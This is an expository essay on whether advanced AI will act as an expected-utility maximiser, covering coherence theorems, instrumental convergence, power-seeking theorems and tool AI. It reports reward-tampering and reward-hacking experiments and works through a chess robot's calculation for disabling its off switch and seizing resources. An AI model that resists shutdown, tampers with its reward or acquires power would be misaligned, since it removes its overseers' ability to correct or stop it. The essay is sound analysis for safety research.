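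| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the laws of probability expose an agent to certain loss | Any restriction on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Preferences and losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

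Thornley finds the same gap in Omohundro's derivation, which assumes that an agent without circular preferences must have a single ranking of all its options. Such an agent may still leave some pairs of options unranked.

A critic replied under Thornley's post with a theorem. If an agent can name a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and no circular series of moves would make it pay more than it receives, then its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. The critic had already acknowledged that the theorem assumes complete preferences by giving the agent a price for every move. Although they agreed about the mathematics, the critic still thought it unfair to accuse earlier writers of an error, because a summary in English never lists every assumption of a theorem. The critic also held that coherence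 theorems can't establish AI risk on their own, since one must separately argue that the AI will have goals.

### Incomplete preferences

Thornley's counterexample to the completeness axiom is a person who has to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. They prefer neither, but they aren't indifferent. If they were, adding even a tiny bonus to one option would make them prefer it, just as they would prefer eleven dollars to ten. But they may still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. They can still pick one if they have to, but an arbitrary pick doesn't show that they are indifferent.

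The owner of the egg (A) prefers it to the egg minus a dollar (A-minus), but has a preferential gap between the album (B) and each of those two options. They might swap A for B, since they don't prefer A to B, and then swap B for A-minus, since they don't prefer B to A-minus. They would end up with the egg they started with and a dollar less.

Their preferences don't force them to do this, because they could refuse either swap without giving up anything they prefer. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss by forbidding them to choose any option worse than one they have already turned down. Someone who has given up A for B will refuse A-minus and keep the album.

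The rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could make it act against its preferences only by excluding Y, for being worse than X, and leaving Z, which is worse than Y. But by transitivity Z would then be worse than X too, and an agent that had looked ahead would have taken X.

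The rule doesn't make the agent's preferences complete. An owner who was indifferent between the egg and the album would have to accept an offer of the egg plus a dollar for the album, but the owner with a preferential gap may still refuse.

### Gustafsson's reply

Gustafsson agrees that the two-step pump is weak, because the owner may refuse the second swap. He constructs a longer pump meant to compel them. The owner starts with the egg and knows that up to four offers are coming.

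| Offer | If they accept, they end up with | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The egg, minus $1 | They get offer 2 |
| 2 | The egg, minus $2 | They get offer 3 |
| 3 | The album | They get offer 4 |
| 4 | The album, minus $1 | They keep the egg and pay nothing |

Suppose they have a preferential gap between the egg and the album that a dollar or two doesn't close. At offer 4, they might choose either option. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave them with the album minus a dollar, which is worse than the album, but not with anything they prefer to the album. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent avoids such a risk when there is nothing to gain, so they would accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then effectively a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and they might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave them with the egg minus $2, but not with anything they prefer to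 the egg minus $1. So they accept offer 1 and pay a dollar for an egg they could have kept for nothing.

Thornley's rule blocks this money pump too. An owner who follows it will refuse the egg minus $2 after turning down the egg minus $1, and will refuse the album minus $1 after turning down the album. They can therefore safely refuse the first offer.

Gustafsson's argument assumes that a choice should depend only on the options that are still open. He discusses a rule similar to Thornley's, that you should stick to a plan unless you prefer to abandon it. He grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but he doesn't think it does. By offer 4, you can no longer get the album for free, and he sees no reason why that lost opportunity should make it irrational to take the album minus a dollar.

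He may be right about what rationality requires, but a forecast about machines depends on what they will do. A machine that follows Thornley's rule is safe from these money pumps whether or not it would be irrational to break the rule. A developer could build the rule in, and training that penalises wasted money could produce it as readily as complete preferences. The machine would need to remember which options it has turned down, which could take a lot of resources over a long life, but a complete ranking of every possible option also takes a lot of resources.

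People may not have complete preferences either. *Choices without preferences* (2025, *Psychological Review*) argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences and that people don't actually have them. It uses incomplete preferences to explain habits usually considered errors, such as sticking with the status quo and taking sunk costs into account. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude that it need not be a problem for rational choice if a small improvement to one option fails to settle a choice.

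Engineers may also have reasons to leave an AI system's preferences incomplete. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose tool-like AI systems whose preferences are consistent within a limited area but can't be represented by a single utility function.

Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour. He finds a clearer gap in the case for continuity. A robot that violates continuity by refusing any chance of injuring someone will pay a cent to avoid even a one-in-a-billion chance. But this isn't a certain loss, because the robot gets a small reduction in risk in return. Gustafsson also concedes that his argument for continuity falls just short of a money pump. Bales suggests that forecasters could still assume continuity to keep their models simple, as long as they remember it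 is an assumption.

### Is full coherence worth the cost?

Even if every violation of the axioms made an agent exploitable, removing every violation might not be worthwhile. Bales points out that a weakness does no harm until something takes advantage of it. A would-be exploiter usually has to know about the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and be able to offer the right trades. For example, if an AI has circular preferences over some rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them.

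Consistent preferences also don't protect an agent from most of the ways people take advantage of one another. Fraudsters give false information, skilled investors profit from those who understand the market less well, and powerful states make threats. An AI with limited resources for improvement might gain more from learning about finance than from removing the last inconsistencies in its preferences.

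Bales takes company boards as evidence that successful organisations can remain exploitable. Boards often decide by majority vote, which can make a board's preferences circular even when each member's are consistent. They still vote this way despite fierce competition between firms, presumably because exploitation is rare or because voting has other advantages. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. This may be because a more intelligent agent notices more distinctions and so has more preferences to keep consistent. He regards neither point as decisive.

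Self-modification is less certain to remove inconsistencies than Omohundro suggests. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor. To remove the cycle, it might make the successor prefer A to C. But the successor would then give up resources to get A instead of C, which is a worse outcome by the original AI's present preferences. Bales notes that this objection applies only if the AI cares about the outcomes themselves, whichever system brings them about.

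Exact coherence may also be beyond any machine's computing power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that many human decisions are computationally intractable, which makes exact maximisation an implausible account of human behaviour, and they mention evidence that people rely on heuristics instead. Bales describes a similar argument about machines. An agent that always acts *as if* it maximises expected utility must find the right answers, even if it never calculates a utility. If nothing can find those answers in a reasonable time, such an agent is as impossible as one built to calculate and maximise expected utility.

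This doesn't rule out approximations, such as dividing the world into fewer states. Yudkowsky adds that if avoiding some inconsistency is too hard for a powerful AI to compute, humans probably won't see the inconsistency either, so the AI may still look coherent to us. This is reasonable for very powerful systems, though people sometimes notice in hindsight that a decision was inconsistent.

Bales concludes that pressures will push AI towards coherence, mainly in situations it is likely to face, and especially where exploitation is a serious risk. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that advanced AI will maximise expected utility.

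### The triviality objection

Another problem is that the claim may be true of everything. Suppose a trader starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences look circular, but Bales shows that we can also describe it as preferring a banana to an apple at the first trade, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third. On this description, it got what it wanted each time and its preferences are consistent.

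Any policy, even that of a robot that drives in circles, maximises some utility function over whole histories. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this point in 2018 to argue that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, names Richard Ngo as agreeing with Shah and Eric Drexler as making a related argument. Without some restriction on the utility function, we can't use the claim that advanced AI will maximise expected utility to predict whether an AI will resist shutdown or sit idle.

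One reply is to state what the agent cares about before looking at its choices. Yudkowsky's example is Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and refuses the machine, he could save two more lives and $900,000 by doing the opposite. As long as his options are small compared with his budget, he can avoid such mistakes only by behaving as if he puts a consistent price on a life. This conclusion is substantial, but it depends on Yudkowsky's assumption that Robert cares only about lives.

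Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference between them. An apple at the third trade is therefore the same outcome as an apple at the first, unless there is a good reason to value them differently. This rule works for a theory of rationality, but a machine's preferences may depend on differences that a philosopher would consider irrelevant.

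Grace disagrees with Shah's conclusion and argues that coherence is a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Such a force could exist even though coherence is compatible with any behaviour. Suppose an AI already wants several things in the world and wastes resources because it pursues them inconsistently. If it corrects this, it will probably get better at achieving what it wants, and it is unlikely to start valuing its past mistakes instead. But this assumes that the AI already wants something. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this limit, since a system without preferences loses nothing by being incoherent.

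Bales thinks the claim can be informative if forecasters have evidence about which utility functions and beliefs future systems are likely to have. They might study present training methods, or argue that capable systems will tend to have fairly simple goals. But the predictions would then no longer follow from minimal assumptions. Good evidence about an AI's goals may also be more useful than the fact that its choices fit a utility function.

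### Reward and the goals that training produces

A system trained to score highly on a reward function need not adopt that function as its goal, so developers can't establish the system's goal just by reading the reward function they chose. In reinforcement learning, the training program adjusts the system's parameters to make behaviour that led to high reward more likely. This doesn't copy the reward function into the system or make reward the system's goal. The AI researcher Alex Turner set out this argument in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*.

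Suppose developers train a delivery robot in a building where the correct desk is always beside a window. The robot might learn to find the correct desk, to find the window, or to do whatever raises its score. All three would earn the same reward in that building, but they would lead to different behaviour in a building where the correct desk is in the middle of the room.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin after training, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. This failure became much rarer when they varied the coin's position in a small share of the training levels. The experiment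 shows that an agent can keep its skills without pursuing the intended goal, but it can't establish that the agent had "reach the end" as a goal, because a habit of moving right would produce much the same behaviour.

Later experiments on language models, however, show that training can sometimes lead a model to tamper directly with its reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote that code in only 45 of 32,768 trials, but they had never trained it to do so.

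*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, found that what a model learns from a reward also depends on the context in which the model earns the reward. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in other settings. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward was the same in both cases, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the reward function alone.

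Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers usually describe goal misgeneralisation as a mismatch between the utility function a system has learned and the one its developers intended. This description assumes that the system has learned a utility function. Training may instead produce a collection of habits and partial aims that work well together in familiar situations. Bales notes that developers apply the pressure towards coherence in the training environment, so a system is most likely to resemble a maximiser in situations like those it trained on.

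## What AI risk arguments derive from the model

The best-known argument about AI risk assumes that a system plans like a maximiser, at least in the situations that matter. It doesn't require the system to have a hostile goal. Omohundro used a chess-playing robot as his example because chess seems harmless. He predicted that, without very careful design, a powerful enough chess robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. These actions would help it win more games, since it can't win any while it is off and can win more with more computers.

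Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system picks the plan with the highest expected utility.
2. Its utility depends on what happens in the world over some stretch of the future, so it has a final goal that it hasn't yet achieved.
3. It can predict roughly what would happen if people switched it off, changed its goal or gave it more resources.
4. For almost any such goal, success is more likely if the system is still running, still has the goal and has more resources.
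5. The system has some way of securing these things that costs less, by its own utility function, than it gains.
6. So the system will tend to preserve itself, keep its goal and acquire resources.

Premise 2 already excludes some maximisers, such as a robot that drives in circles and values only its present movement. Premise 5 often goes unstated, and much of the criticism is about it.

Bostrom calls his version the *instrumental convergence thesis*. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps the agent get something else. According to the thesis, a few such goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drives" because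 it suggests an inner urge, and people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

An agent with a modest goal may still use a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines a maximiser that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check increases its confidence by less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if it has nothing better to do and loses nothing by using the resources.

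Some of the goals on the list depend more on the agent's circumstances. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs. An AI with access to reliable expert advice might also have little use for more intelligence of its own.

### When an agent would change its own goal

For software, Bostrom thinks keeping the final goal matters even more than survival, since a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, its future actions would work against everything it now wants, so it has a reason to guard against this. Bostrom allows four kinds of exception:

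- Other agents may be able to see its goals and refuse to deal with it unless they trust it. It could then gain by adopting a final goal of keeping its promises. Omohundro describes a similar case in which an agent makes itself value revenge, and shows others that it does, to deter attacks.
- Others may simply care what its goals are, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
- It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
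- Part of its utility function may take up a lot of memory and almost never affect a decision, so the agent deletes that part.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, makes the more basic objection that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if this is right, a machine that scores plans by their long-run effect on its present goal will give a low score to plans in which it drops that goal. To do this, the machine must be able to model changes to its own reasoning, which AIXI can't do.

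### The switch-off calculation

Suppose a chess robot's only final goal is to win a match next month, so a win has utility 1 and any other outcome has utility 0. If the robot keeps running, it will win with probability 0.9. If its operators switch it off, it will win only if its opponent withdraws, which has probability 0.1. The robot thinks there is a 0.2 chance that they will switch it off, which it could prevent by disabling the switch.

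If it accepts the risk, its expected utility is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If the agent disables the switch, its expected utility is 0.9 minus the utility it loses by doing so. It will therefore disable the switch unless that loss is more than 0.16, which is the chance of being switched off (0.2) multiplied by the difference that would make to its utility (0.9 − 0.1).

| Part of the calculation | What it stands for | Premise |
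|---|---|---|
| Choosing the option with the higher score | The robot maximises expected utility | 1 |
| 1 for a win and 0 for anything else | It has a goal it hasn't yet achieved | 2 |
| 0.2 | It can predict what its operators may do | 3 |
| 0.9 against 0.1 | It is more likely to succeed if it keeps running | 4 |
| A cost below 0.16 | Prevention is cheap enough | 5 |

The robot's utility function determines what it counts as a loss. Time spent on the switch instead of on practice is a loss because it makes a win less likely, but an injury to the caretaker matters to the robot only if it affects the match.

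The calculation also assumes that the robot's attempt will work. Suppose the operators will certainly switch it off if they catch it tampering. If its chance of success is 50%, trying scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is much worse than 0.74. Tampering is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80%, even if it has no other downside. A weak system and a strong one with the same goal may therefore behave differently, so good behaviour from the weak one is poor evidence of how the strong one will behave.

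A different utility function can reverse the result. If the designers subtract 0.2 whenever the robot interferes with its switch, prevention scores at most 0.7 and the robot leaves the switch alone. But a fixed penalty may be too small. If the chance of a switch-off rises to 0.5, leaving the switch alone scores only 0.5, and the robot will interfere despite the penalty. The robot may also find a way to avoid the penalty. Omohundro expected that a system with an aversion to modifying itself would build other agents to do the forbidden work. A penalty that also covered those agents would remove the incentive, if the designers could define it.

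Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes goals that reverse the result more directly. An agent that wants only to die has no reason to protect itself. One that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has reason not to gather resources, because stopping to do so would delay the milk. If we swap the chess robot's numbers, so that its goal succeeds with probability 0.1 if it runs and 0.9 if it is off, accepting the risk of shutdown scores 0.26 and preventing shutdown scores at most 0.1. The robot would not disable the switch, but it would accept a penalty of up to 0.64 to make sure that somebody used it. That could be a problem of its own if the quickest way to get switched off were to frighten the operators.

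The calculation also changes for Russell's proposed machine, which is uncertain about the human preferences it is supposed to satisfy. It treats an operator reaching for the switch as evidence that its plan is bad. If carrying on in those cases would succeed only 5% of the time, disabling the switch scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73, slightly less than accepting the risk. The machine then has a reason to let people switch it off, as long as it expects their judgement to be better than its own.

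### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't value

One worked case can't show what happens for "almost any" goal, so several researchers have tried to prove general results. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model the universe as a set of regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and more resources in a region may let it do more there. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final state of each region.

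Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems concern what they call a *cheap lunch*, a series of actions in one region that may need resources at first but returns them all and produces more. Building solar panels could be an example. Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without that region's resources. They prove that every optimal strategy then extracts resources from the region. The same holds for an agent that does care about the region, if it gains more elsewhere than the region's state could ever be worth to it. For example, if the state of a meadow can change the agent's utility by at most 5, and the meadow's resources would add 8 elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the meadow.

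The model predicts that a powerful maximiser will leave the human region alone only if its utility function gives it a reason to, or if taking the region's resources would use up more than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent can take energy both from Earth and from elsewhere in space, in reply to people who think the abundance in space would lead an AI to ignore us. Each square metre of land gets around ten million joules of sunlight a day, so an agent would pass up energy on Earth only if extracting it took a lot of resources. They expect the agent to trade with humans only while trade brings in more than force would.

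Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds this result plausible but unsurprising for agents that don't care about humans. He compares their indifference to his own toward coffee beans, which he grinds up every morning. For agents that do care about humans, the result depends on how much they care. Thorstad expects designers to give the human region a large weight, in which case the agent would move resources into that region from elsewhere.

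Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a partial answer with a toy example, where each region is a row of bits and the agent wants as many ones as possible, with some regions counting for more. The agent can burn a bit, permanently ruining it, to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit. If it doesn't value a region and there are enough zeros elsewhere, it burns every bit there, or all but one. If it does value the region, it burns bits or turns them into ones until at most one zero is left. Either way, it changes the region. A large weight on a region protects its inhabitants only if the utility function measures something they want. The theorems give no reason to think designers would fail to ensure this, as Thorstad points out, or that they would succeed.

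The model also places the agent outside its environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that this makes it a crude way to study self-preservation.

### Keeping options open

The best-known theorems deal with survival more directly. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent that moves between finitely many states, always knows which state it is in and gets a reward that depends on the state. The paper assumes the agent follows an optimal policy and examines what such policies have in common across different reward functions.

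They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from there, and γ is the factor by which it discounts each further step. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula leaves out the present reward, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite. If every state's reward is an independent random number from 0 to 1, being off for good has a power of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With nine places to choose from, the power is 0.9.

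Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favour by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose a robot can end up in a workshop, in a charging bay or switched off, and can stay in whichever it picks. The rewards 1, 5 and 9 can be assigned to these three states in six ways, and being off gets the 9 in two of them. A robot that maximises its average reward over an endless future therefore avoids being off in the other four. If it had 99 places to settle in besides being off, it would avoid being off in 99% of cases.

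Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can settle permanently in any of at least three states, more ways of reassigning rewards among states favour ending up elsewhere than in any given one of the three or more. A permanent "off" state is one such state, so policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid entering it. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

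For agents that discount the future, the theorems require one set of options to contain a relabelled copy of another, a condition that can easily fail in a messy environment. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no reason to keep options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The results concern optimal policies, but trained systems are rarely optimal and, as Turner later argued, need not pursue their reward.

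Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting states. Suppose we replace the single "off" state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep in different ways. It can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would mean we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all those states as much the same. Thorstad agrees, but if so, the number of states we draw in a diagram is not a good guide to what an agent will do.

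He also doubts that reassigning rewards gives evidence about any particular agent. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who prefers robbery, but this doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most reassignments favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Likewise, if an AI has learned to prefer shutdown to harming people, that may not be luck.

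Turner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They say their result describes what to expect of an arbitrary reward function without further information, and they accept that designers provide such information by trying to choose a good one. So the disagreement is about how much training narrows down a system's goals. Training in the CoinRun experiment was compatible with more than one goal, but reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are not a random sample of the goals an agent could have.

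### Agents whose goals we don't know

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney assumes less about the agent's goals and environment. His agent makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, and ends up with one of at least three possible outcomes. It maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random. Shuffling a set of utilities among the outcomes doesn't change how likely that set is, every range of utilities has some probability, and the agent is almost certain not to value every outcome equally.

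Tarsney measures power by the lotteries that an agent can bring about. He proves that if one path offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the random agent is more likely to take it. If the extra lotteries let the agent improve on anything the other path offers, whatever the agent's goal, it takes the path with probability 1. It would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there. Survival is an approximate example, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could perhaps get the same one by doing nothing.

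These two results don't depend on counting or shuffling outcomes, so the Dreamland objection doesn't affect them. But one real option rarely keeps open every possibility that another does, because most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney has weaker results for cases where one set of lotteries contains a relabelled copy of another, and these do rely on shuffling.

He also proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict what random agents tend to choose. Suppose an agent can take one of two paths, and there are four possible outcomes. The first path lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

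| Agent | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it favours one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The two agents want different kinds of power, and we can't tell which kind an agent will seek without knowing something about its goals. The exception is an agent with a chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects most maximisers to find this attractive unless they would have to give up a lot to get it or already have good prospects. If future AIs have many rivals of similar strength, he thinks the theory may predict little about them.

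Gallow also gives his agent random desires but finds less support for the thesis. He distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one because it would take time and he would likely fail. He proves that in a single choice between any two options, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more options, it is more likely to prefer those that leave less to chance. In his illustration, the probabilities of preferring each of three options are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

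Gallow finds that an agent facing a series of choices is biased towards keeping its desires, as Bostrom predicted, and towards having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. A highly disruptive agent might leave more to chance by surviving than by dying, and an agent that makes itself smarter may find it harder to predict its later choices.

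Gallow's and Tarsney's models differ in what they count as an outcome. Gallow's outcomes include the act that led to them, as Hibbard's histories do, so no option can offer every lottery that another does, and Tarsney's strongest results can't apply. Gallow's approach is more realistic in one way, since an agent may care how it gets something. But he also assumes that the value of one possible world is unrelated to the value of any other, which isn't true of an agent that wants paperclips. It will value all the worlds with many paperclips, and steel is useful for reaching most of them. Gallow has said that objections should target his probability distribution over desires, and has asked critics which distribution they would use instead. A good answer requires evidence about how training shapes goals.

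### From useful to catastrophic

Even if most agents would pursue some power, they might not take over the world, and very few people want to rule it. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk needs a much stronger claim, which he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*. This is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue something like power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad uses himself as a contrasting example. He wants his salary every month, and more money would help with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

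In the switch-off calculation, this is a claim about the cost in premise 5. An agent that cares about people loses utility by harming them, perhaps far more than 0.16. Some people reply that a superintelligence could do anything at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. He is partly right, because greater skill doesn't change how much the agent minds the harm, but it does reduce the time, energy and risk a takeover requires, whatever the agent wants.

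The usual reason to think an AI wouldn't mind human disempowerment is that its goals would be misaligned, meaning they differ from what people intended. Thorstad points out that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. The argument works only if systems care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighs everything.

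Russell imagines an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and it refused, saying it would aim to save lives and end suffering. He takes this as evidence that systems trained on human language won't interpret their instructions so crudely. The refusal is good evidence that the model understood what people want, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do after long training for results and with a real chance to act, because a system can know that something is wrong without caring about it.

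Thorstad and Gallow argue that the theorems and informal arguments don't establish that catastrophe is the likely outcome, though they don't claim to have shown that advanced AI would be safe. Their criticism matters for anyone who bases a confident forecast on those theorems or arguments, but less for someone deciding whether to take precautions. As Tarsney remarks, a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

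### How much of the model the argument needs

The theorems all assume an exact maximiser, which no real system is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith assumes much less in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which considers systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), a system has advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It has agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives.

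A system is strategically aware if the models it uses to make plans represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Such a system could work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

| The rational-agent model | Carlsmith's version |
|---|---|
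| Probabilities for every possible state, updated exactly | Reasonably accurate predictions about power |
| Complete preferences and a single utility function | Objectives that guide its plans |
| The best of all possible policies | Plans good enough to beat the best humans at some important tasks |

Carlsmith also includes systems close enough to planners that the difference doesn't affect predictions, so he doesn't need to settle how they work inside.

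The switch-off calculation mostly still holds when the model is weakened in this way. The chess robot only has to recognize that it is more likely to win if it keeps running, find a way to keep running, and have no preference against what that involves. It doesn't need the figure of 0.74 or a utility for every possible outcome. A system with circular preferences over rare minerals could meet those three conditions as well as a perfectly consistent one, so the coherence arguments aren't essential to the case for risk.

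Some departures from the model do block the argument that a robot will disable its off switch. A robot that only follows fixed habits won't touch a switch it has never encountered. Incomplete preferences can also block the argument, depending on which options the robot has no preference between. If it has no preference between a future in which it keeps running and one in which its operators switch it off, and still has none when keeping running requires a small sacrifice, it has no reason to make that sacrifice to disable the switch.

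Having assumed less about rationality, Carlsmith has to argue for more about the world. Thorstad sets out his case as six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
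4. Some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so multiplying their probabilities gives an overall probability. For example, assigning 0.8 to each of the six premises gives about 0.26. Instrumental convergence supports the fourth premise and part of the third, because it is hard to find useful goals that power wouldn't help with. It has no bearing on whether anyone will build such systems, and it can't show that they would succeed in taking power from everyone else.

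## Whether an AI can have accurate beliefs without pursuing goals

The chess robot disables its switch because the same machine predicts the results of its options, prefers some results to others, and acts. One proposal for avoiding this danger is to build only the part that predicts. The machine would answer questions or rank plans, and people would decide what to do. For example, the parcel company could buy a forecasting system that estimates the probability that a door is locked, and let a human courier choose the route.

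### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known case for this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the argument. Karnofsky's example of what he called a *tool* was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. Users can ignore that route, and the program has no goal that would lead it to trick them into taking it.

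| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data | The same |
| Step 2 | Explain the result to the user, including likely effects and good alternatives | Carry out the action |

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose which version of step 2 to write. Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to describe the tool as wanting anything, because neither of its steps is an instruction to bring something about. He also complained that Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* assumes what it needs to show, because it defines an AI as a system that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them.

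Collecting data is an action, so a tool that needs more data might seem to need some agency. Karnofsky answered that the tool would take its data as fixed and report what further data would help. People could let it gather some kinds of data by itself once they had seen that this worked.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) accepts that such a system might be the best choice, but denies that it would be simple or obviously safe. Much of the difficulty is in explaining the result. If the system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. The programmers might therefore have it search for explanations that people understand, and it will find whatever scores highest by their definition of a good explanation. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a forum commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest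 way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

A program that chooses its words for their effect on the reader is choosing an action, even if it can only print text. Filling in a fixed template avoids this, but the output may be useless. For example, the full reason for a chess computer's move can be a tree of billions of positions, which is too many for anyone to read.

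### Does finding the truth require a goal?

According to the LessWrong wiki, Yudkowsky argues that every intelligence is necessarily an agent, because it selects correct beliefs from a much larger number of incorrect ones. His own version is more careful. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, written in 2008, four years before Karnofsky's critique, he says that an AI built only to answer questions still "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose what to learn, which computations to run and which answers to give. Good answers are so rare among the possible ones that only a powerful search will find them. He warns that a badly designed system might fill the universe with tiny users asking easy questions.

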